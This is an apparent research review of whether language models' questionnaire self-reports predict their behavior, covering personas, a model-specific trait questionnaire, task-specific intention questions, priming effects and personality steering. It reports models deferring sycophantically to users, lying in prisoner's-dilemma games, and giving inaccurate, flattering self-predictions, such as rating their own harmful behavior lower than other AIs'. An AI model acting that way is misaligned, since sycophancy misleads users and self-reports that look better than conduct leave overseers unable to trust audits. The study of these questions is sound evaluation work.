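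These results are compatible because each study measured something different. Han and colleagues counted the directions of associations between runs, Song and colleagues compared rankings of traits, and Yang and colleagues measured the distance between two scores. A model's associations could have the expected directions even if it rated itself far too favorably on every trait. The 0.90 correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from ranking only five traits. If replies and questionnaire answers were unrelated, there would still be about a 29% chance that at least one of eight models would reach that figure.

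### Giving the model a persona

Persona prompts avoid the problem of too little variation because they deliberately change the self-report. Han and colleagues gave models personas, such as "agreeable, supportive, compassionate", and compared them with models under the default prompts. They then tested how well each measure predicted which runs had the persona. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that a run had the persona by about 50, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by 1.03, which is almost no change.

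Across three wordings of the persona, the figure for sycophancy ranged from 0.95 to 1.38, and at least one of these results was significant, so there may be a small effect. A second persona, "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", raised self-reported self-regulation with every wording but had no reliable effect on the number of cards turned.

These two tasks might miss a real change in behavior. The card prompt tells the model to earn as many points as possible, so a model that works out the best number of cards for the given payoffs will give the same answer whatever persona it plays. In the conformity test, a compassionate persona has no obvious reason to drop a moral judgment because a user disagrees. Instruction-tuned models also already describe themselves as agreeable, so a disagreeable persona, which Han and colleagues didn't try, might have changed their behavior more.

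Yang and colleagues assigned personas with a target score of 4 or 2 on one Big Five trait at a time, then measured how far the models' self-reports and decisions were from the target. Self-reports missed by 0.44 points on average and decisions by 0.59, and self-reports were closer than decisions in 12 of the 14 models. If a model's decisions ignored the persona and stayed at one score between 2 and 4, they would miss by 1 point on average. The personas therefore changed the decisions, which contradicts the near-zero effects that Han and colleagues found.

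The choice of situations probably explains part of the difference, since Yang and colleagues kept only those that showed the trait in people. Their scoring may also explain some of it, because their behavioral measure includes some self-description. The judge reads the model's explanation as well as its number, so a model that explains itself in character can score higher without choosing very differently.

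Song and colleagues gave models demographic personas, such as an elderly person or someone with right-wing views, and compared the resulting changes in values with real differences between groups in a large European survey. A cosine similarity of 1 would mean that the values changed in the same proportions as in people, and 0 that the two patterns were unrelated. The similarity averaged 0.60 for the long values questionnaire and −0.03 for the models' replies, although the replies did change with the persona. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that three commercial models with assigned personalities differed significantly from people in how those personalities showed in disputes.

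A persona affects decisions more when the model is prompted to reason about it first. Yang and colleagues asked models to state their assigned traits, say which ones the situation involved and plan a response that fit them. This reduced the average gap between self-report and decision by 21%, and 12 of 13 models improved. In a further comparison on seven models, only reminding the model of its persona produced about four-fifths of the full procedure's reduction.

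## Does a questionnaire written for language models do better?

Human questionnaires may predict models' behavior poorly because they measure the wrong traits. The Big Five describe how people differ, but they don't cover some of the ways models differ, such as how readily they refuse harmless requests and how many disclaimers they add. Han and colleagues found that trait scores rarely predicted behavior, a result they have since reported for 18 models. The reason could have been that the models' self-descriptions were inaccurate or that the traits were designed to describe people.

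Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving a model a personality test to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse. They argue that psychologists model each answer on a test as a constant, plus a loading multiplied by the trait, plus noise, and that they estimated the constants and loadings from people. Two groups' scores are comparable only if members with the same level of the trait give the same distribution of answers, a condition called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to define traits for AI systems and build new tests to measure them.

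Their argument applies most directly to comparisons between models and people. A questionnaire could rank models correctly against one another even if it failed to put them on the same scale as people. In 2026, Contreras tested a separate question, whether new traits would predict behavior any better.

### Building the questionnaire

Contreras began with habits that researchers had already seen vary between models, such as agreeing too readily with users, refusing harmless requests, hedging and adding unrequested detail. For each of 12 such habits, Contreras wrote five multiple-choice scenarios and 20 statements for models to rate from 1 to 5, for a total of 300 items. The statements describe observable habits instead of feelings, and they use "tend to" instead of "always" because almost every model answers absolute statements the same way. Contreras also avoided statements that require a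 model to admit a fault. Few models will agree that they refuse requests unnecessarily, for example, so one item reads "I decline requests that others might consider acceptable".

Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times in March 2026, each time in a new conversation, which produced 225,000 answers. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras used half of the runs for a factor analysis of the 240 rated statements and settled on five factors. The final questionnaire keeps the 100 statements that loaded at least 0.40 on one factor and less than 0.30 on all the others.

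| Factor | Items | Alpha | Example, with the answer that raises the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 29 | 0.97 | "I treat each interaction as a single question-and-answer exchange" (disagree) |
| Deference | 26 | 0.97 | "I provide balanced assessments even when a user is clearly looking for reassurance" (disagree) |
| Guardedness | 16 | 0.94 | "I would rather over-refuse than under-refuse" (agree) |
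| Boldness | 10 | 0.93 | "I take creative risks in my responses" (agree) |
| Verbosity | 19 | 0.94 | "I often include a preamble" (agree) |

These figures are excellent by the usual standards. When Contreras repeated the analysis on the other half of the runs, Tucker's congruence was at least 0.957 for every factor. But both halves came from the same 25 models, so the result shows that those models answer consistently, not that a new set of models would produce the same factors. Contreras also repeated the analysis leaving out one developer's models at a time. Congruence stayed high for most factors, but for verbosity it fell to 0.61 without OpenAI's four models.

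### Do the factors measure what their names suggest?

Within each factor, every item counts in the same direction. A model raises its responsiveness and deference scores only by disagreeing with statements, and its other three scores only by agreeing. A general habit of agreeing or disagreeing could therefore produce a high alpha without any underlying trait.

Some of the items make this a serious possibility. A model scores higher on responsiveness by disagreeing that it follows instructions exactly as stated, but also by disagreeing that it uses its own judgment about what a user needs. It scores higher on boldness by agreeing that it states things plainly without qualification, but also by agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. The verbosity items fit their label better, since most describe adding something the user didn't ask for.

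Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how large this habit can be. They gave 56 models a 300-item Big Five questionnaire with roughly equal numbers of items worded in each direction. People who agree with neuroticism items like "I worry about things" tend to disagree with reversed items like "I keep my cool", and their average ratings on the two kinds of item correlated at −0.82. In language models the correlation was 0.68, because some models gave higher ratings to everything. In the paper's statistical model, this habit accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the stable variation, where r is that correlation. This is 9% for people and 84% for language models.

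They also examined 29 scales and tasks for personality and risk-taking. Models' answers had alphas from 0.85 to 0.96 when nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, but the items hardly correlated when the directions were balanced. So response bias alone could produce alphas about as high as Contreras's.

That doesn't prove that bias produced them. Meyer and colleagues tested mostly small models, and their ten commercial models were less biased than the rest. Contreras used mostly large, recent models. A single habit of agreeing would also make all five factors correlate strongly. Some pairs do, with the signs we would expect (responsiveness correlates −0.63 with boldness, and deference −0.64 with guardedness), but most of the other correlations are weak. Contreras acknowledges that a tendency to agree may inflate the alphas.

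Careful design can reduce the problem. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models across 45 human questionnaires. They then built a 48-item questionnaire from models' response patterns, with one scale for claims of distress and loss of control and another for warmth and a sense of meaning. They wrote three versions with no wording in common, and models' scores on the same scale correlated 0.84 on average across versions. In a later test on open models, the two scales correlated 0.36 with each other, which fell to 0.03 after an adjustment for the tendency to agree. Plisiecki and colleagues did not compare the scores with behavior, and they limit their claims to how models present themselves.

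### Comparing the scores with the models' writing

Contreras did make that comparison. Each model replied five times to each of 20 everyday requests, four for each factor, giving 2,500 samples. In one request, a user plans to boil an expensive steak for 20 minutes and asks for thoughts, and the model can defer or object. Another asks for the difference between a crocodile and an alligator, which a model can answer briefly or at length.

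A group of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on five statements, one per factor. The statement for guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked". Three of the tested models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also acted as judges. They rated all the replies on the same statements, except that no judge rated replies from its own developer's models.

Across the 25 models, human and judge ratings correlated 0.51 on average, so the replies contained real differences that a good questionnaire could have predicted. Self-reports and human ratings correlated 0.09 on average, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

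| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.26 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.71 |

None of the five observed correlations is significant on its own. With so few models, the interval around each one extends roughly 0.35 to 0.45 in either direction, and Contreras estimates that it would take about 50 models to reliably detect a true correlation of 0.40. Each correlation could therefore be far from its true value, although the low average is harder to dismiss.

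Guardedness is the most surprising failure, because human raters measured it more reliably than any other trait and agreed with the judges about it most closely. Llama 4 Maverick's own questionnaire answers put it slightly below the average model for guardedness, but human raters scored it almost two standard deviations above average.

A mismatch between the items and the ratings may explain part of this. Only six of the 16 guardedness items are about refusing requests or treating them as risky, and most of the others describe an impersonal or neutral tone, whereas raters judged whether the model held back. The main score also averages ratings over all 20 requests, including one for a Mother's Day card, where a model that seems to hold back is probably just being brief. On the four requests written to test guardedness, such as one for a thriller scene in which the hero gets a fake driver's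 license, the correlation was 0.35. The interval for that correlation also includes zero, and the typical model had only seven human ratings on those requests. Counting refusal phrases in the replies didn't provide a clear alternative measure of guardedness, because human raters tended to see the models that used more of them as less guarded.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

To find out how much noise the human ratings contained, Contreras split each model's ratings into two random halves, averaged each half, and correlated the two sets of averages across the 25 models. A correlation r between halves implies a reliability of 2r/(1 + r) for the full set, since averaging twice as many ratings removes some of the noise. For verbosity, the reliability was 0.31, which means the halves correlated at only about 0.18.

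The self-reports were almost perfectly repeatable, so even if they matched true verbosity exactly, their correlation with these ratings could be no higher than about √0.31, or 0.56. Dividing the observed correlation of 0.40 by 0.56 gives about 0.71, which estimates what the correlation would have been with perfectly reliable measures. Psychologists call this adjustment the correction for attenuation.

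The same correction barely changes the correlations for the other factors. Guardedness has a ceiling of 0.78, so its correlation only goes from −0.14 to −0.18. Noise in the ratings therefore can't explain why self-reported guardedness failed to predict behavior.

The corrected correlation for verbosity is very uncertain. If the true reliability were 0.50 instead of 0.31, it would be 0.57. The observed correlation also depends heavily on GPT-5.4 Nano, which had by far the lowest self-reported verbosity and the lowest human rating for verbosity. The correlation is slightly lower, at 0.35, when calculated from the per-model scores that Contreras published, and it drops to about 0.11 without GPT-5.4 Nano. When Contreras left out one developer at a time, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.47.

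Text counts, which involve no raters, give weaker support. Self-reported verbosity correlated 0.12 with the number of words in a model's replies, 0.26 with the number of disclaimers and 0.35 with the number of offers to continue helping. Only the last correlation was significant, and barely. Offers to help are also the closest match to the questionnaire, which has several items about offering more help and none about total length. This suggests that models' self-reports may be partly accurate for specific, countable habits.

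### Why did model judges agree with the self-reports?

Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings, even though the judges' and human ratings correlated 0.59. If a single quality explained all three correlations, self-reports and human ratings should have correlated at least 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31. The shortfall suggests that self-reports and the judges' ratings both reflect something that the human ratings don't.

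Contreras suspects that self-reports and judges agree because training gave the models and the judges the same idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. A model would then describe itself in those terms, and a judge would favor replies that fit them. Length, formatting and exclamation marks don't explain the agreement, since the correlation between self-reports and judges rose to 0.67 after Contreras controlled for them.

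The evidence for a shared bias is weak. With 25 models, the shortfall could be due to chance. The difference between 0.53 and 0.18 is barely significant (p = 0.042), but not after correcting for tests on five factors. Contreras withdrew a stronger claim made in an earlier version of the paper after correcting an error that had counted some items in the wrong direction. The judges may also have noticed something real that people missed, since people who rated the same reply for responsiveness often disagreed. But correcting for this disagreement only raises the figure for human ratings from 0.18 to 0.26.

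Even a possible bias of this kind matters for studies that use model judges to validate self-reports. With model judges alone, Contreras would have found a correlation of 0.53 and could have concluded that the responsiveness scale works. Adding more judges, or checking that they agree, would not reveal a bias they all share. Judges also weigh some features differently from people. Their verbosity ratings correlated 0.87 with word count, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. Researchers therefore need human ratings of at least some of the same replies, or a measure of behavior that doesn't rely on a judge.

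### Is it an improvement?

The average correlation of 0.09 is no evidence that the new questionnaire works better on models than questionnaires written for people. It also doesn't show that the new questionnaire works worse than questionnaires do in people, because the top of the interval, 0.18, is just below the human benchmark of 0.20, and noise in the ratings lowered the correlations. Contreras gave the same models the Big Five Inventory, but the two questionnaires can't be compared directly because the raters scored only the five new factors.

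Contreras goes too far in concluding that, because the traits come from models, borrowed human vocabulary can't explain the gap. The items describe model habits, but the factors come from how models answer statements about those habits, and the models' behavior may group differently. If a responsiveness score partly reflects a tendency to disagree with statements, it could fail to predict responsive writing even when a model has accurate information about its own habits.

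The study also covers a narrow kind of behavior. Raters judged the style of ordinary chat replies, and none of the requests rewarded the model for lying, gambling or exploiting a partner. A model's self-report could fail to predict how original its fairy tales sound and still predict its choices when they have consequences.

The multiple-choice scenarios provide the strongest reason to doubt the rated statements. In each scenario, the model reads a user's request and picks which of four replies it would be most likely to give. Contreras shuffled the options, so a tendency to agree or choose high numbers could not affect the score. Both formats are self-reports about the same habits, so the models should have ranked similarly on each, but the average correlation between the two was −0.07. With only five scenarios per habit, some of this disagreement is probably noise.

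## Do questions about one specific task do better?

The Big Five Inventory and Contreras's questionnaire ask what a model is generally like. In people, answers to questions about a single planned act predict behavior much better than broad traits do, with an average correlation of about 0.47. In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether models' answers also predict behavior better when the questions describe the task that comes next.

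### From traits to intentions

The questions follow the Theory of Planned Behavior, which the psychologist Icek Ajzen developed to explain particular acts rather than whole personalities. According to the theory, people form an intention from their attitude (whether they think the act would be good or pleasant), the subjective norm (whether others expect or approve of it) and perceived behavioral control (whether they think they can do it). They then carry out the intention if they actually have enough control.

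In *Constructing a Theory of Planned Behavior Questionnaire*, Ajzen advises researchers to define the behavior by its target, action, context and time before writing any questions. For patients recovering from surgery, the behavior might be exercising for at least 20 minutes, three times a week, for the next three months. The questions repeat this description, and the researcher later asks whether the patient did exactly that. Someone who loves sport but has just had a knee operation might score high on a question about being energetic and low on these questions.

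The questionnaire item "I see myself as someone who is cautious" doesn't specify an act, setting or period. For the card task, Kocielnik and colleagues used the item "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently" and specified the next 20 rounds of the game. A model can be careful with medical questions but reckless with virtual points, and only the second item is specifically about the points.

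Each set has 13 items, rated from 1 to 7, on attitude, norm, control and intention. Ajzen's norm items are about people who are important to the respondent. Models have no family or friends, so the new items are about whether the model feels an expectation from outside itself.

### Eleven models, four tasks

The 11 models included Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.3 70B. For each task, the questions named one of two strategies, and every model answered questions about both strategies in separate runs.

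| Task | Strategies in the questions | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Card task, 20 rounds | Loss-averse, or gain-seeking | Average number of cards turned |
| Sycophancy, 52 moral dilemmas | Independent judgment, or deferring when uncertain | Share of answers changed to match the user |
| Honesty, 30 factual questions | Calibrated confidence, or keeping confidence stable | Accuracy of stated confidence, and its change on review |
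| Implicit bias, six word-pairing tests | Unbiased, or fast and intuitive | Strength of stereotyped pairings |

Kocielnik and colleagues compared these questions with the Big Five Inventory. They asked the questions either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. They varied the runs with either the 27 combinations of settings that Han and colleagues used or 30 persona prompts. They did not tell the model to act in line with its answers.

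The study correlated each model's ratings of a strategy with how closely its behavior fitted that strategy. Most of these within-model correlations are based on 54 runs, covering 27 settings and two strategies.

### Answers in the same conversation

When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.25, or 0.40 without the implicit-bias task. It was highest for honesty (0.67, using attitude), followed by sycophancy (0.47) and the card task (0.22), both using intention. For each of these three tasks, the most predictive Big Five trait had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07. Across all four tasks, three of the 88 Big Five correlations were statistically significant, fewer than chance would usually produce.

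The correlations vary widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an overall correlation of 0.75 and Qwen3-235B one of 0.72, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had −0.53. Excluding implicit bias, the paper reports 64 correlations for individual models on the specific questions. Of these, 33 are significantly positive and nine are significantly negative.

The Big Five had little chance of doing well in this comparison. When Kocielnik and colleagues repeated the inventory in a new conversation with the same prompt, temperature and seed, a model's new scores correlated with its first ones at only 0.01 for openness, 0.03 for conscientiousness and 0.10 for neuroticism. Differences between runs were therefore almost entirely noise, which can't predict anything lasting. The paper cites acceptable Cronbach's alphas as evidence that noise isn't the problem, but alpha only measures whether the items agree within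 a run.

Personas made openness much more repeatable, with a correlation of 0.61 between conversations. In the same-conversation runs with personas, openness correlated 0.21 with the number of cards turned, which is about as well as a broad trait predicts a specific behavior in people. This is one result among many, so it may be a fluke, but it suggests that the Big Five's near-zero correlations come partly from how little the runs differed.

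### Priming or a lasting disposition?

A model that has just answered 13 questions about a strategy can see those answers when it starts the task. Its behavior may match the answers because both reflect a lasting disposition that would also show in other conversations. It may also match because of priming, where seeing the questions and answers makes the model more likely to act in line with them. Running the task in a separate conversation removes the priming but should leave a disposition intact.

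The table gives the correlations between answers and behavior in each condition. The last two columns give the correlations between matching runs of the two kinds of conversation, first for answers and then for behavior.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate | Separate, with personas | Stability of answers | Stability of behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
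| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.59 | −0.02 |
| Card task | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

Sycophancy is the clearest case of priming. Models gave fairly similar answers about it in both conditions, but their behavior changed once the answers were no longer in the context. They almost never switched to the user's opinion after questions about independent judgment, but they switched 43% of the time after questions about deferring and 55% of the time with no questionnaire. Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 reversed their behavior almost completely. An auditor who asked about independence and then tested for it in the same conversation would conclude that these models resist pressure, even though they often give in during ordinary use.

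The card task shows priming too. Models turned 8.1 cards on average after questions about a loss-averse strategy and 18.9 after questions about a gain-seeking one. With two loss cards in the deck, the chance of avoiding both is about 56% when turning 8 cards and 16% when turning 19. Models turned 8.9 cards without a questionnaire, so the gain-seeking questions changed their behavior much more than the loss-averse ones did. The weak correlation in separate conversations is harder to interpret than the one for sycophancy, because models' answers about the card task weren't stable either.

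Even questions that don't mention the task can change behavior. After answering the Big Five Inventory, models turned 13.2 cards instead of 8.9 and deferred to the user 17% of the time instead of 55%. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that the answers make traits and values more prominent, and that these influence what the model writes next. They didn't try showing a model the questions without its answers, so we can't tell whether the questions or the answers matter more.

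Questions can influence people as well, but much less. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 tests and found that asking people about their intentions shifted their behavior by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, found an average effect of only 0.06 standard deviations in 43 trials. The six trials with plans registered in advance showed no sign of an effect. People usually forget a questionnaire after filling it in, whereas a model rereads the whole questionnaire before every move.

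Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive overall correlation in separate conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.65, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 0.38 to 0.66. Four models' overall correlations became significantly negative, including Qwen3-235B's, which dropped from 0.72 to −0.14.

Personas didn't restore the correlation for any of the other nine models, and they weakened it in the two that had kept it. They did make the answers more stable. Answers about intentions, for example, correlated 0.67 between conversations with personas and 0.53 without them. But the personas were descriptions like "A former Olympic discus thrower" and "A TV show set designer", which have little bearing on how many cards a model turns or whether it defers to a user. Yang and colleagues did find changes in decisions when they assigned personas a level on one trait at a time. So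 varied characters don't produce a link between answers and behavior, but personas written around risk or deference might.

### What the correlations measure

If a model has a disposition, stronger intentions should also go with more of the behavior. For most of these tasks, however, the correlations mainly reflect the difference between the two strategies. Suppose a model rates independent judgment 6 and deferring 3. After the questions about independent judgment, it never defers, which fits that strategy perfectly. After the questions about deferring, it defers 40% of the time, which fits less well. If runs about the same strategy differ little, the correlation over all 54 runs will be close to 1, even if higher ratings don't go with a better fit among the 27 runs about each strategy.

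The paper's scatter plots show two such clusters for sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. The card task is the only one where ratings and behavior also rise together within a strategy. Kocielnik and colleagues also checked whether a larger difference between a model's two ratings went with a larger difference in its behavior. The correlation rose to 0.46 for the card task but fell to −0.02 for sycophancy. The card task therefore provides the best evidence that stronger intentions go with more of the behavior, though only within one conversation.

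In separate conversations, the task isn't paired with a strategy, so the analysis apparently scores the same behavior against both strategies. The correlation then depends mostly on whether a model gives the higher rating to the strategy its behavior is closer to, which is nearly a yes-or-no result for each model and task. The 54 runs therefore provide much less evidence than their number suggests, and the paper's narrow margins of error understate the uncertainty about how other models would behave.

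#### Implicit bias

Kocielnik and colleagues count the strong negative correlation for implicit bias as agreeing with theory, reasoning that people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. They report that 41 of 77 correlations are significant and in the expected direction. Eight of those 41 are negative correlations for implicit bias, which count as successes in that total but as failures in the overall average of 0.25, because they lower it.

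Research on people doesn't lead us to expect a strong negative correlation. In a meta-analysis of 126 studies, Hofmann, Gawronski and colleagues (2005) found an average correlation of 0.24 between the Implicit Association Test and what people said about themselves. The correlation was higher when the two measures matched more closely in content. Kocielnik and colleagues included the test partly as a control, because the Theory of Planned Behavior covers deliberate acts and shouldn't apply to automatic associations. That reasoning implies a correlation around zero.

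There is a simpler explanation than suppressed bias. Models' word pairings were strongly stereotyped and hardly changed from one strategy to the other. If a model rates unbiased categorization higher but still produces stereotyped pairings, its behavior is a poor fit for the strategy it prefers and a good fit for the other. The scoring alone then produces a strong negative correlation. The paper also describes the models that most endorse unbiased categorization as the most biased. That claim requires a comparison between models, and the paper's own comparison gave a coefficient of only −0.03. The data do support the conclusion that models say they will categorize without bias and then don't, which is evidence against trusting their self-reports.

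#### Honesty

Honesty is the only task in which the correlation clearly remained positive across separate conversations, but a few models account for most of it. The correlation was 0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.95 for Qwen3-235B and 0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Seven of the other eight models were at 0.15 or below. The overall average of 0.53 implies an average of about 0.16 for those eight.

"Honesty" here means confidence calibration, as it did for Han and colleagues, so the correlation isn't evidence about lying. A model can also follow both strategies at once, since one that is well calibrated from the start has no reason to change its confidence on review. No single measure of behavior covers both strategies, and part of the jump between them may come from how the paper scores each one.

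The system prompt for the specific questions told the model to answer as a participant in a study and not to mention being an AI, and the card and sycophancy tasks came with similar instructions. Some of the answers may therefore describe an imagined human participant rather than the model itself. Kocielnik and colleagues can't tell whether this happened from the outputs of commercial models alone, although the same group has studied smaller models by steering their internal activations.

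### Self-knowledge or knowledge of the task?

A specific question gives the model more information about the task, which could improve its answer even without any self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* with nine models, running three of them both with and without reasoning. They used nine evaluations of behavior such as sycophancy, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and lying under pressure. For sycophancy, for instance, they measured how often each model abandoned a correct answer in each academic subject when a user objected. They then asked the model to predict those rates and correlated its predictions with the measured rates.

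When a model had only a general description of the situation, the average correlation between what it said about itself and how it behaved was 0.04. Showing it the exact questions from the evaluation raised this to 0.24. But when Blandfort and Pawar showed models the same questions and asked about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation with the model's own behavior was slightly higher, at 0.28. Averaging what the other models said about themselves gave 0.35, and averaging how they behaved gave 0.53.

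So models seem to answer from a general idea of how AI assistants behave. The one consistent effect of the question's subject was that models predicted rates of harmful behaviors about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the sycophancy evaluation, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, whatever the subject.

These correlations compare situations, while those of Kocielnik and colleagues compare runs and strategies, so the figures can't be compared directly. The controls would still be useful in the earlier experiment. If Claude Haiku 4.5's answers about calibration predicted Llama's behavior as well as Llama's own answers did, even the surviving honesty correlation wouldn't show that a model's answers reflect anything specific to that model.

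### What specific questions cost an editor

Suppose an editor makes a model more careful with money and wants to know whether it will now defer to users more often. Asking the model about a loss-averse strategy in the card task won't help, because that question is specific to the card task. Kocielnik and colleagues compare each set of questions only with its own task, so their results don't show whether intentions in one task correlate with behavior in another. The Big Five predict behavior poorly, but an editor could try to forecast side effects from the correlations between those broad traits.

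An editor could write specific questions for many tasks and look for factors among the answers. But the editor would have to choose the tasks in advance, and the side effects that most need forecasting are those nobody thought to test. The editor would also have to ask the questions in separate conversations from the tasks, and most of the correlations disappeared when questions were asked that way.

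Blandfort and Pawar found that fine-tuning models on records of their own behavior could improve the models' predictions of that behavior. But fine-tuning also changed the behavior, so the models partly described how they had behaved before the training. The improvement also didn't carry over broadly to other behaviors.

Specific questions may not save much work. Asking about both strategies in the card task takes 26 ratings, while the task itself takes 20 short answers. The whole experiment by Kocielnik and colleagues needed about 103,000 calls to the models and cost around $200. A questionnaire would be far more useful for long tasks in which a model uses tools and deals with other people, because those are expensive to set up and measure. But in the four evaluations of this kind that Blandfort and Pawar used, models that saw the opening of each task made predictions that correlated with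 their own behavior at between 0.06 and 0.22.

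## When a trait is induced in a model, do cooperation and honesty follow?

When researchers push a model toward a trait, its behavior often changes as the trait's name suggests. For example, models steered toward agreeableness cooperate more, and models trained to agree with callous statements tell more lies. These experiments are the best evidence that a model's self-description and behavior can change together. But some measure only behavior, and none shows that questionnaire scores predict the behavior of a model in which no trait has been induced.

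### Steering a model toward agreeableness

In *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) had Mistral-Nemo, an open model with 12 billion parameters, play ten-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got one year in prison if both cooperated and three if both defected. If only one defected, that player went free and the other got five years. The researchers derived a steering vector for each Big Five trait from contrasting prompts and used it to strengthen or weaken the trait.

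Agreeableness had the largest effects. These are the median rates:

| Behavior | Unsteered | More agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with an opponent that always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates once the opponent stops defecting | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defects after the opponent defects | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Breaks its word to an altruistic opponent | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Breaks its word to a selfish opponent | 0.70 | 0.10 |

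More cooperation is not always an improvement. Against an opponent that always defects, each cooperative move adds two years to the model's sentence, so the agreeable model would serve about 39 years over ten rounds instead of 30. When both players were agreeable, they served 60% fewer years in total than an unsteered pair. Two players together serve between two and six years a round, so a 60% fall means the unsteered pair served at least five and the agreeable pair at most 2.4. The agreeable pair must therefore have cooperated nearly all the time. But models steered toward agreeableness or conscientiousness did worst individually when they met players with other traits.

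The last two rows of the table come from a version in which the players announce a move before making one. The opponent's announcement is random. The model then chooses an announcement and a move, and the lying rate is how often the two differ. Steering toward conscientiousness also reduced this rate, to 0.10 with the altruistic opponent and 0.20 with the selfish one.

This apparent gain in honesty may only reflect the gain in cooperation. A model that always announces cooperation lies exactly as often as it defects, so steering that stops it from defecting also stops it from lying. An honest but uncooperative model would announce that it was going to defect and then do so. To tell whether honesty itself improved, we would need to know how often each version announced cooperation in the rounds where it defected.

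The experiment also covers only one model and one game, and its main results don't include questionnaire scores. They show that a direction derived from prompts about agreeableness changes how the model plays, but they don't show that the model's self-report changed by a corresponding amount.

In people, agreeableness correlates only 0.12 with prosocial behavior across economic games, and findings for the prisoner's dilemma vary between studies. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) summarizes two of these studies. Kagel and McGee (2014) found that agreeableness strongly predicted cooperation in a repeated game, while Lönnqvist and colleagues (2011) found that low neuroticism and high openness predicted it, but only when players could win real money.

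### Prompting a model with a trait or value

*Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai et al., 2026) tested GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, setting one Big Five trait at a time to an extreme value. Agreeableness again had the strongest effect, and the other four traits had comparatively little effect in any model. Personality descriptions tended to make the earlier models cooperate more but also made them easier to exploit. The later models cooperated more selectively, especially with opponents that tried to exploit them. Even at the extremes, no model became clearly exploitative, which the researchers suggest may result from safety training.

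In *Interpolative Decoding*, Yeh, Cadigan and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of a trait gradually. They wrote a "high" and a "low" description of the trait and calculated the probability of each possible next token (a word or part of a word) under the high description (P_A) and the low one (P_B). They then scored each token by P_A + λ(P_A − P_B) and converted the scores back into probabilities. A large positive λ favors tokens that are more likely under the high description, and a large negative λ favors tokens that are more likely under the low one.

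The model then played a dictator game in which it divided $100 between itself and a coworker. Across seven values of λ from −30 to 30, the amount it gave correlated 0.74 with the strength of honesty-humility, 0.49 with agreeableness and −0.03 with emotionality. Yeh and colleagues point out that these traits fall in the same order in people. However, the correlation for honesty-humility is nearly three times the 0.26 found in people playing this game.

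Much of that difference could come from the range of trait levels tested. Most people are near the middle of a trait, whereas λ runs from one extreme description to the other. If people's trait levels were about four times as spread out and the relationship were otherwise unchanged, a correlation of 0.26 would become 0.74. The descriptions are also close to instructions for the game. The one for high honesty-humility includes a sentence saying that the model never takes advantage of others, and the model then has to choose how much money to keep.

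The correlation is also with the strength of the prompt, not with a questionnaire score. In a separate test, Yeh and colleagues gave the model a description of a level of each Big Five trait and some sample answers, then had it answer other items for the same trait. Its scores correlated 0.69 to 0.83 with the intended levels. Prompts therefore change both questionnaire answers and giving, but these experiments used different traits for each and never directly compared the answers with the giving.

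#### Values and donations

In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used prompts based on ten basic human values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. One prompt begins "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". They gave seven open models a 40-item values questionnaire and five other measures, then combined the answers given under different prompts into a simulated population.

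In the main choice task, a player can keep 15 shekels or give them to an anonymous partner, in which case a charity receives another 15. For each model, the researchers correlated the ten values with choices in the game, then compared this pattern with the one found in a study of people. The two patterns correlated at 0.78 on average, and between 0.59 and 0.88 for individual models.

These figures measure whether the values that go with giving in people also go with giving in models, not how strongly a model's values correlate with its giving. The patterns would match perfectly even if every correlation were three times as large in the models as in people. The human pattern is also uncertain because it comes from 46 business students. In a sample that small, a correlation has to reach about 0.29 to be statistically significant.

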